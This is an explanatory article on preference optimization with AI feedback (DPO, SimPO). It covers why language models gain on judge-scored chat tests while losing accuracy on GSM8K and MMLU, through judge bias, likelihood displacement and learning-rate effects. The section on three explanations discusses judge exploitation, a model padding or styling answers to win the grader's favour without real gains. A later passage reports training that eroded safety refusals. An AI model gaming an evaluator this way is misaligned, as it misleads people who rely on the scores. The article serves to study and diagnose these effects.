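# Gains on judge-scored tasks that come with losses on objectively graded tasks

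## How models are trained on AI preferences and how the two kinds of test work

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences from another AI model. Its win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 26.0% to 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that a language model grades. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 50.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers.

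A recurring result among language models trained on AI feedback is that scores rise on judge-scored tests but stay flat or drop on answer-key tests. AI feedback means preference labels or scores that come from a language model or a trained reward model instead of from people. In a judge-scored test, a language model grades or compares answers to open-ended prompts. In an answer-key test, a program checks each answer against a known one or runs the code. The results may differ because the model learned to exploit the grader, because it lost an ability, or because the measurement is at fault. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the training works and what each test measures.

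### From imitation to preference

After pretraining, a language model continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. SFT makes the example answers more probable, but it doesn't teach the model which of two plausible answers is better. Preference optimization does this by training on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better answer.

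People supplied the preference labels at first, but human labelling is slow and expensive. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly replacing human labellers with language models, whose errors can be systematic. Random labelling errors tend to average out over a large dataset, but a consistent preference for longer answers does not, and training on more labels from the same source reinforces it. According to the paper, adding a few human comparisons to a large number of AI-labelled ones doesn't generally help either.

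Much of the academic work uses one dataset, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It contains 63,967 prompts, each with four answers from models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt at once and had to write a rationale for each score.

Preference optimization needs pairs, so users of the dataset convert these ratings by averaging the four scores (or taking a separate overall score) and calling the higher-rated answer the winner. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that this conversion loses information, because a pair rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2.

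UltraFeedback's prompts include all the questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Training on UltraFeedback may therefore expose a model to the test questions, along with GPT-4's judgments of how truthfully other models answered them. Cleaned copies of the dataset leave these prompts out, so a TruthfulQA gain is hard to interpret without knowing which copy a team used.

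Calling GPT-4 on every new answer costs money, so many teams instead use a reward model, which is trained to score answers as a stand-in for preference. Two reward models come up repeatedly in this literature. PairRM follows the design in *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023). It reads the prompt and two answers as a single input and outputs its confidence that one answer beats the other. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that scoring answers separately would miss the subtle differences between good models' answers. The Hugging Face model page, *PairRM* (2023), lists six training datasets. Most contain human comparisons, but one is UltraFeedback, so PairRM partly reproduces GPT-4's ratings.

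Wang and colleagues' ArmoRM scores one answer at a time. A Llama-3 8B model predicts 19 ratings for the answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small second network weights the ratings according to the prompt, so that safety can count for more on a risky request than on an algebra problem. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted from each one a multiple of the verbosity rating, chosen so that the two were no longer correlated on the UltraFeedback dataset. This seems sensible, but a model trained against ArmoRM will drift toward answers unlike those in UltraFeedback, and the correlation may not be zero for them.

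### Reinforcement learning and the DPO loss

The older way to use preferences is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a reward model or judge scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

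Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer that the model samples, $r(x,y)$ its score, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over prompts and answers. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers resembling its training data.

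Rafailov and colleagues showed that the sampling loop is unnecessary under one assumption, the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The best possible solution to the objective above has a known form: multiply each $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. When two answers to the same prompt face each other, the awkward rescaling term cancels. What remains is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss needs only a fixed list of pairs:

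$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\right], \qquad \Delta_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

$D$ is the dataset of pairs, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ now averages over the pairs. The index $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure how far the log-probability of each answer has moved from its value under the reference model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\beta$ again controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. Meng and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO.

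Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the winning answer a log-probability of −120 and the losing answer −100. (The numbers are large because log-probabilities add up over every token.) Training starts from the reference model, so both ratios have a logarithm of zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. After some updates, the winning answer's log-probability has risen by 5 to −115, and the losing answer's has fallen by 12 to −112. The difference between these changes is 17, which $\beta$ scales to 1.7. Since $\sigma(1.7)$ is about 0.846, the loss has dropped to 0.168. The pair also has less effect on the next update, because its weight has fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-1.7)$, or 0.154.

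The losing answer in this example is still more probable than the winner, at −112 against −115, because the DPO loss depends on how far each answer has moved relative to the reference model, not on their final order. The loss would be the same if the winner had fallen to −130 and the loser to −127. The changes would then be −10 and −27, again 17 apart, but the winning answer would be about 22,000 times less probable than before training. That may do no harm if the probability has moved to other good answers, but it is harmful if the winner was a correct solution and the probability has moved to incorrect ones. Meng and colleagues suggest a failure of this kind as one possible reason for falling mathematics scores. Their own method, SimPO, uses the average log-probability per token in place of the ratios and needs no reference model.

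DPO in this form is offline, meaning that the pairs exist before training begins. For the Llama run, Meng and colleagues came closer to live feedback by sampling five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the starting model, scoring them with PairRM, and keeping the best and worst as a pair. They did this once, while other teams repeat the cycle with the updated model. Reinforcement learning comes closest to live feedback, since the model writes new answers throughout the run and the judge scores each one.

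A judge's errors spread differently in offline training and reinforcement learning. Offline, the model can learn only what separates winners from losers in its pairs, so if the winners are longer, it can learn to write longer answers. In reinforcement learning, the model can happen to produce a feature that no answer in any dataset had, and if the judge scores that feature highly, later updates will keep strengthening it. Some training uses a verifiable reward, where a program compares the answer with a key or runs tests. This leaves much less room for such errors, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers.

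### How a judge-scored test produces a number

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's own raw score was 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones. Most later work therefore reports the length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long.

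*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder, mostly technical prompts selected from 200,000 user queries. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, compares a model's answer to each prompt with a baseline answer from an older GPT-4. It first writes its own solution, then rates on a five-point scale which answer it prefers and how strongly. Judges tend to favour the answer shown first (or, less often, second), so each pair is judged twice, with the positions swapped. A Bradley-Terry model turns the resulting 1,000 judgments into a win rate against the baseline, and resampling the judgments gives a confidence interval. A second version has 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts and newer judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

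MT-Bench is smaller and older. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. It has 80 questions, ten in each category from writing to mathematics, and each question has one follow-up. In the usual setting, the judge sees one answer at a time and grades it from 1 to 10, and the test score is the average grade. MT-Bench is poor at telling models apart, and a change of a tenth of a point usually means little. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models of the time and found that MT-Bench could separate only 22.6% of the possible pairs with confidence, against 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

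There is a decent case for trusting these judges on average. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with each other. It was weaker at judging mathematics. In a small trial of ten mathematics questions, each judged in both answer orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. In one case, the answers it was judging misled GPT-4 on a problem it could solve on its own. So a model can get worse at arithmetic without its judged score falling much.

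Another concern is that related models supply the training ratings and grade the tests. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, PairRM was trained partly on those ratings, and GPT-4 Turbo grades AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. If both GPT-4 versions overvalue the same features of a response, a model can learn to produce those features in training and score higher on the tests as a result.

### How an answer-key test produces a number

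The evaluator has two main ways to get an answer out of the model, and they fail differently.

In likelihood scoring, the evaluator presents a question, computes the probability that the model gives to each listed option, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. When options differ in length, evaluators often use the average log-probability per token, because longer strings have lower totals. MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions across 57 academic and professional subjects, is usually scored by likelihood. The model writes nothing, so the method needs no parser or length limit, and a change in writing style cannot directly disrupt the scoring. However, the method does not measure the text that users of a chat model see.

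In generation scoring, the model writes a full response and a program looks for the answer in it. For GSM8K, the evaluator typically shows the model five worked examples, has it solve a new problem in words, then extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. A correct solution scores zero if the program extracts the wrong number or the response hits the output limit before it is finished. IFEval also scores generated text, but it uses code to check whether the response follows instructions instead of comparing it with an answer key. Its roughly 540 prompts contain instructions such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or valid JSON. The score is the share of these instructions that the responses satisfy, so a well-formatted response can pass even if it is full of errors.

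TruthfulQA has both an objectively graded form and one closer to a judge-scored test, so a score labeled only "TruthfulQA" is ambiguous. In the multiple-choice form that public leaderboards have used, the score is the share of probability that the model places on the true answers in a list. In the generation form, people or a trained grading model judge the model's written answers.

The scoring method can affect how a pair of results should be interpreted. In Meng and colleagues' Llama run, MMLU fell by 1.4 points and GSM8K by 18. If MMLU is scored from option likelihoods and GSM8K from written solutions, formatting problems could affect the two scores differently, so the comparison cannot establish that the model kept its knowledge but lost its reasoning.

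One should not expect scores on the two kinds of test to move together in any case. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) notes that answer-key tests tend to ask many questions on a narrow subject, whereas judge-scored tests ask a few questions on each of many subjects and leave part of the grading standard unstated and up to the judge. Across eight leading models, the judge-scored Arena-Hard correlated at only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench. HELM and LiveBench, both broad answer-key collections, correlated at 0.94 with each other. Eight models is a small sample, so I would not rely on the exact values, but the gap is wide.

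### Three explanations and what they predict

Suppose a training run raises a model's Arena-Hard score and lowers its GSM8K accuracy.

One possibility is judge exploitation, in which the model raises its score through features that the judge overvalues, without a matching gain in quality. If so, the gain should shrink when the evaluator controls for style. Li and colleagues showed this clearly without any training. When they instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer in more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. However, exploitation explains only the rise. A model can learn to pad its answers without getting worse at arithmetic, so the GSM8K loss would need a separate explanation.

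In a real tradeoff, the training that produced the judged gain also reduced some of the model's abilities. The loss should appear under any fair scorer, meaning one that credits a correct answer however the model words it. It should also grow with training strength, for instance with more steps, a higher learning rate or a smaller $\beta$. This loss is usually called an "alignment tax". Alignment researchers had used the phrase more loosely before, but its current sense in this literature comes from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work. The InstructGPT team trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning on human preferences and saw performance fall on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the run recovered most of the loss. The preference labels came from people, so a tradeoff can occur without a flawed AI judge.

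The remaining possibility is a measurement artifact, an apparent change caused by the prompt format, the answer parser, the output limit or sampling noise. Better scoring should make it disappear. Meng and colleagues list mismatched chat templates as one possible cause of their models' lower mathematics scores. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's, and a model trained with one template can do worse when the test uses another or none. Sampling noise is easier to rule out in their case. The Llama model went from 906 correct answers to 669 on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, a drop of 18 percentage points, and chance alone would move that difference by only about two points.

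More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Training might make a model write longer answers, which raises its judged score. The extra length might push some correct solutions past the output limit, and the same training might also make the model worse at arithmetic. Raising the limit would then recover part of the loss, showing that the tradeoff is smaller than it looked. For any given run, it is usually useful to estimate how much of each change a given cause explains.

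A judged gain can be real even when answer-key scores stay flat. Zheng and colleagues observed that people strongly prefer chat models to the base models underneath them, though the two score almost the same on MMLU and HELM. They compared LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, which they had fine-tuned from it on conversations. Both correctly answered a question about what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, so an answer key for that question would have scored them equally. When then asked for three ways this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs.

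## SimPO and DPO in 2024: higher chat scores, lower mathematics scores

The Llama-3-8B-Instruct run with the 18-point fall on GSM8K was one of 36 that Meng and colleagues reported, covering four starting models and nine training methods. They designed the comparison to show that SimPO beats DPO on chat tests, and they put the mathematics results in an appendix. After users of the released Llama models complained about lower GSM8K and MMLU scores, Meng and colleagues also varied the learning rate. The learning rate affected GSM8K scores far more than the choice between SimPO and DPO did.

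### The SimPO objective

DPO scores an answer by how far its log-probability has moved from the reference model's value. But the reference model plays no part when the trained model writes an answer. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the winning answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses that average directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l) - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad \bar\ell_i = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

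Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $y_i$, so $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the winning and losing answers. The loss on a pair drops below 0.693, the value at which DPO training starts, only when the winner's lead exceeds the target margin $\gamma$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$.

Suppose the winner's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.8 and the loser's −1.0. Multiplying the difference of 0.2 by $\beta = 2.5$ gives 0.5, and subtracting the margin of 1.4 leaves −0.9. Since $\sigma(-0.9)$ is about 0.289, the loss is 1.24, even though the winner is already ahead. To reach the margin, the lead has to grow to $1.4/2.5 = 0.56$ per token, which makes the winner's tokens on average about 1.75 times as probable as the loser's.

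Dividing by length keeps the model from reducing the loss by favouring long answers. When Meng and colleagues removed the division in a run on Mistral-7B, the answers became longer and more repetitive, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

The SimPO loss, like the DPO loss, depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. SimPO also has no term that ties the model to its starting point. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models to keep the model from drifting. They warned that, in principle, a SimPO model could reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

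### Four starting models and nine methods

Two of the four starting models were base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Meng and colleagues first fine-tuned these on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 conversations, and then trained them on UltraFeedback's existing answers. The other two were the chat versions that Mistral and Meta had already released. For these, the preference pairs came from the model's own answers, which PairRM ranked. Meng and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately and trained for one pass over the preference data.

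| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: start | DPO | SimPO | GSM8K: start | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 28.13 | 21.76 | 22.21 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 40.49 | 40.33 | 35.25 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 46.32 | 38.67 | 31.54 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 68.69 | 49.81 | 50.72 |

Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all eight runs, and GSM8K accuracy fell in all eight, by 0.2 to 18.9 points. The smallest fall, for DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, amounts to two or three of the 1,319 problems, so that run gained almost ten points of win rate with no measurable loss in arithmetic.

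Results on the other tests were mixed for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Arena-Hard rose from 22.3 to 32.6 with DPO and 33.8 with SimPO. MT-Bench, the third judge-scored test, barely changed with either method, going from 8.1 to 8.0 with GPT-4 as judge and from 6.9 to 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo. MMLU fell from 67.06 to 66.88 with DPO and 65.63 with SimPO. TruthfulQA rose from 51.66 to 59.01 with DPO and 60.70 with SimPO, which may partly reflect UltraFeedback's overlap with that test. The average of the six answer-key tests dropped by only 1.6 points with SimPO, because the TruthfulQA gain offset half of the GSM8K loss.

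In this case, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 5% shorter than the starting model's, so longer answers do not explain the higher win rate. In the other three cases they were much longer, and twice as long for the fine-tuned Mistral, so the length adjustment matters more there. The win rates could still reflect other features that GPT-4 Turbo may overvalue, such as headings and lists.

The nine methods fall into two groups on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO include an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the winning answer. They gained 0.9 to 5.3 points of win rate and lost 1.3 to 4.1 points on GSM8K. DPO, IPO, KTO, R-DPO and SimPO have no such term. They gained 7.1 to 18.7 points of win rate and lost 10.5 to 24.8 points on GSM8K. Across all nine, win rate and GSM8K accuracy have a correlation of −0.91. This looks like a real tradeoff, but the methods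 differ in many ways, and some may have changed the model less.

The pattern is much weaker for the base models. The fine-tuned Mistral scored 28.13% on GSM8K and had a win rate of 8.4%. KTO raised these to 38.51% and 13.1%, and ORPO raised them to 42.15% and 14.7%. SLiC-HF and CPO also gained about five points on GSM8K. KTO, which learns from answers individually marked good or bad, has no SFT term, so that term cannot be the whole reason for the gains. Perhaps a model that is weak at arithmetic can still improve by training on the worked solutions in UltraFeedback, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already strong enough that its score was more likely to fall.

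RRHF's score on the same Mistral model instead fell to 4.78%, despite its SFT term. Meng and colleagues describe ORPO as the only method that avoided consistent losses, and they credit ORPO's SFT term. But ORPO also lost about four points on each of the two Instruct models.

### What each part of the gain cost

In a second version of the Llama model, v0.2, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with the stronger reward model ArmoRM as the source of labels and raised $\beta$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 3. SimPO's win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 50.72% to 55.65%. With the new labels, DPO's win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 49.81% to 54.51%. Better labels improved both scores, so a high win rate did not require all of the original mathematics loss. Both models still scored well below the starting model's 68.69% on GSM8K.

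To investigate the complaints, Meng and colleagues retrained with learning rates smaller than the $10^{-6}$ used for the released model. The learning rate sets the size of each update. They scored the retrained models with ZeroEval, a set of evaluation scripts that uses the same setup for every model and gives no worked examples. The last column shows the number of GSM8K points lost per point of win rate gained, compared with the row above.

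| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | GSM8K cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 | |
| $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 | 0.05 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 | 0.16 |
| $10^{-6}$ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 2.15 |

At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, the model gained 18.6 points of win rate, about two-thirds of the eventual 27.7. Its GSM8K score fell by 1.5 points, or about 20 problems, which is within sampling error, and its MMLU score rose slightly. Doubling the learning rate added the remaining 9.1 points of win rate but lowered GSM8K by 19.6 points and MMLU by 7.4.

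I think this is the most informative result in the paper. If the tradeoff is real, the loss should grow with training strength, and it does. But if each gain in chat quality came with a fixed loss in arithmetic, the decline would have been much steadier. The size of the loss in the released model mostly reflects a decision to train hard enough to get the highest win rate. The sweep has only one run per setting and no setting between $5\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, so the decline could be gradual or sudden within that range.

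It is also unclear how much the last 9.1 points of win rate reflect better answers. Meng and colleagues did not collect human votes on the Llama models, and AlpacaEval 2 adjusts only for length. If those points came from features that the judge scores too highly, users of the released model got worse arithmetic and very little improvement in chat.

### One model under two test setups

Meng and colleagues also ran the v0.2 model through the older Hugging Face leaderboard tests, whose prompts include five worked examples for GSM8K and MMLU. Readers can therefore compare the same training run under two setups.

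| Test | Starting model | SimPO v0.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, five examples | 68.69 | 55.65 | −13.0 |
| GSM8K, ZeroEval | 78.5 | 57.4 | −21.1 |
| MMLU, five examples | 67.06 | 66.51 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, ZeroEval | 61.7 | 54.9 | −6.8 |

Before running ZeroEval, Meng and colleagues suggested that a mismatched chat template might be contributing to the lower mathematics scores. If a fault specific to the leaderboard setup had caused the loss, the loss should have shrunk or disappeared in a different setup, but it was eight points larger on ZeroEval. A template mismatch is still possible, because Meng and colleagues don't specify the template used in either setup, and a poorly matched template could have affected both.

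The learning-rate sweep is stronger evidence against the template explanation. All three SimPO models in the sweep learned from data in the same format and took the same test, yet two of them scored about as well as the starting model. A template mismatch could still matter if the more strongly trained model had become more sensitive to its template, or that model may have written correct answers in a form that the scoring program missed. Meng and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of wrong answers by cause, so we can't rule out either possibility, but a loss of ability looks like the more likely explanation for most of the 19.6 points.

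The model seemed to have kept its knowledge on the leaderboard version of MMLU, and Meng and colleagues report in their appendix that knowledge was largely retained across methods. But its MMLU score fell by 6.8 points in ZeroEval.

The two results may differ because the leaderboard version, as is usual for MMLU, compared the probabilities of the listed options, while ZeroEval had the model write out an answer. The model could have retained the facts while its written reasoning became less reliable. If so, the ZeroEval result is more relevant to a chat model's users. An unchanged MMLU score from a single setup is therefore weak evidence that preference training did no harm.

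### How a correct answer can lose probability

Meng and colleagues credit Pal and colleagues with the idea that falling probabilities for correct solutions could explain the lower mathematics scores. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall "likelihood displacement" and define it as a decrease in the average log-probability of the winning answers while the training loss also decreases.

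If the preferred answer is "2+2=4" and the rejected answer is "2+2=5", the model gives the shared tokens "2+2=" the same probability in both, because the text before each of them is identical. Those probabilities cancel when the loss compares the two answers. The loss on this pair therefore depends only on the final digit, and training on it does not directly keep "2+2=" probable.

At that point, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Every token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_v$. The dot product $W_v \cdot h$ is the token's score, and the model turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. The gap between the log-probabilities of "4" and "5" is therefore

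$$\log p(4) - \log p(5) = (W_4 - W_5)\cdot h$$

Moving $h$ in the direction $W_4 - W_5$ widens this gap fastest. The vectors for "4" and "5" are likely to be similar, since both are digits that appear in similar places. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including much of what made "4" a good continuation. A third token whose vector points along the remaining direction can gain more than "4" does.

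A made-up example in two dimensions shows the effect. Let $W_4 = (1, 0.2)$ and $W_5 = (1, -0.2)$, let some unrelated token have the vector $(-0.5, 1)$, and start from $h = (5, 0)$. At this point "4" and "5" each have a probability of almost exactly 0.5. The direction $W_4 - W_5$ is $(0, 0.4)$, so training increases the second coordinate of $h$. When that coordinate reaches 5, the probability of "4" has risen to 0.86. When it reaches 10, "5" is below 0.01, but "4" has dropped to 0.37 and the unrelated token is at 0.62. The DPO loss falls throughout because the gap between "4" and "5" keeps growing.

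Razin and colleagues produced the effect in real models by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. This was harmless because the tokens that gained most were variants such as a lowercase "yes". But when they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. A correct number in the middle of a calculation has few harmless variants, so displacement seems likely to harm arithmetic.

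For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of which pairs carry the most risk, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big(\sum_k h^w_k\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_k h^l_k\Big) - \Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the winner and the loser. A higher score means the two answers have more similar hidden vectors, and lowering the loser's probability is more likely to lower the winner's too. For the "2+2" pair the two sums are nearly identical, so the score is close to zero. Answers of similar length that have little in common score well below zero. On UltraFeedback, the measure correctly identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement.

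Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain how the process can accelerate. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers, $\pi^+$ for the winner and $\pi^-$ for the loser, and find that the ratio of the two derivatives is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

Once the winner is 100 times as probable as the loser, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the loser's probability as to the same change in the winner's. Training then mostly lowers the loser's probability, and the winner's falls too because the two answers share many tokens and patterns. Probabilities sum to one, so answers outside the pair become more probable. This argument depends somewhat on the choice of variable, since the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two log-probabilities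 are equal and opposite. But Yan and colleagues did see the predicted sequence in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible answers. The winners' probabilities rose and then fell, while the probabilities of answers outside the training pairs grew.

Yan and colleagues also tested DPO on mathematics, using two of Baichuan's language models. The training problems came from MATH, a set of competition questions, and the test problems came from MATH and a second dataset, SuperCLUE-Math. GPT-4 was given the standard solutions and graded the models' solutions from 1 to 5. Averaged over the two datasets, the 13-billion-parameter model earned full marks on 32.2% of problems before training. This rose to 37.1% when both answers in each training pair were the model's own, and fell to 26.8% when both came from elsewhere. The effect was weaker in the 33-billion-parameter model, which scored 44.5%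 before training, 47.5% with its own answers and 46.6% with answers from elsewhere. They attribute the difference to the model's own answers starting out more probable, so that the rejected answers take longer to reach the very low probabilities at which training becomes unstable.

It is unclear how much of the Llama loss comes from likelihood displacement. Meng and colleagues found that raising the target margin $\gamma$ on Mistral-7B lowered the average log-probability of winning answers, and that moderate increases also improved the win rate. So displacement occurs under SimPO and can accompany better chat scores. But they did not measure the probability of correct GSM8K solutions before and after training, which would directly test whether displacement explains the loss.

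Yan and colleagues' results suggest that training on a model's own answers should be safer, yet Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose preference pairs consisted of its own answers, had the largest GSM8K losses in the 2024 comparison. However, two samples from the same model may resemble each other closely, which makes displacement worse according to Razin and colleagues. The evidence so far doesn't settle which of these opposing effects is stronger on chat data.

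### Adding the SFT term

If the problem is that winning answers lose probability, one fix is to reward the model for keeping them probable. Meng and colleagues tried this by adding $\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ inside the square brackets of the SimPO objective, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers, done at the same time as preference optimization.

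Adding the SFT term in the v0.2 setup raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.65% to 64.06%, recovering about two-thirds of the 13 points lost. It also lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%, a loss of 12.3 of the 27.7 points gained. Scores on ARC (a set of school science questions) and TruthfulQA each fell by about three points, so the term did not preserve scores on answer-key tests in general.

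A lower learning rate looks like the better remedy. At $5\times10^{-7}$, plain SimPO had a win rate of 44.6%, three points higher than with the SFT term, and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. The comparison is rough because the two GSM8K results come from different setups, but ZeroEval showed the larger loss for the released model, so the change of test is unlikely to make the low learning rate look better than it is. Meng and colleagues report only one version of the SFT run, and a smaller $\lambda$ or a combination of both remedies might do better than either.

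The SFT term is also a limited remedy for displacement. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs in which both answers were often refusals. The refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a test of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because training moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Adding an SFT term helped less than removing the pairs with high CHES scores. The same filter might help with mathematics, where correct and incorrect solutions are often nearly identical, but the experiment covered only refusals. Filtering could also remove the pairs that teach a model to notice a single wrong step.

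### Gemma-2-9B

In September 2024, Meng and colleagues applied the same method to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model of similar size, and this time mathematics scores did not fall. They again sampled the model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts and labelled them with ArmoRM.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K, ZeroEval | MMLU, ZeroEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
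| DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, $8\times10^{-7}$ (released) | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, $10^{-6}$ | 71.0 | 58.3 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

The released Gemma 2 model's win rate rose by 21.3 points, and its GSM8K accuracy rose by 0.6. Even at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, at which Llama lost 21 points, Gemma's GSM8K accuracy was unchanged. The prompts, the reward model and the method were the same as for Llama, so they are not sufficient to cause the loss, and something about the starting model matters. Meng and colleagues suggest an underlying difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 checkpoints but do not identify it. Gemma may tolerate larger updates, which could be tested by raising its learning rate further to see whether accuracy eventually falls.

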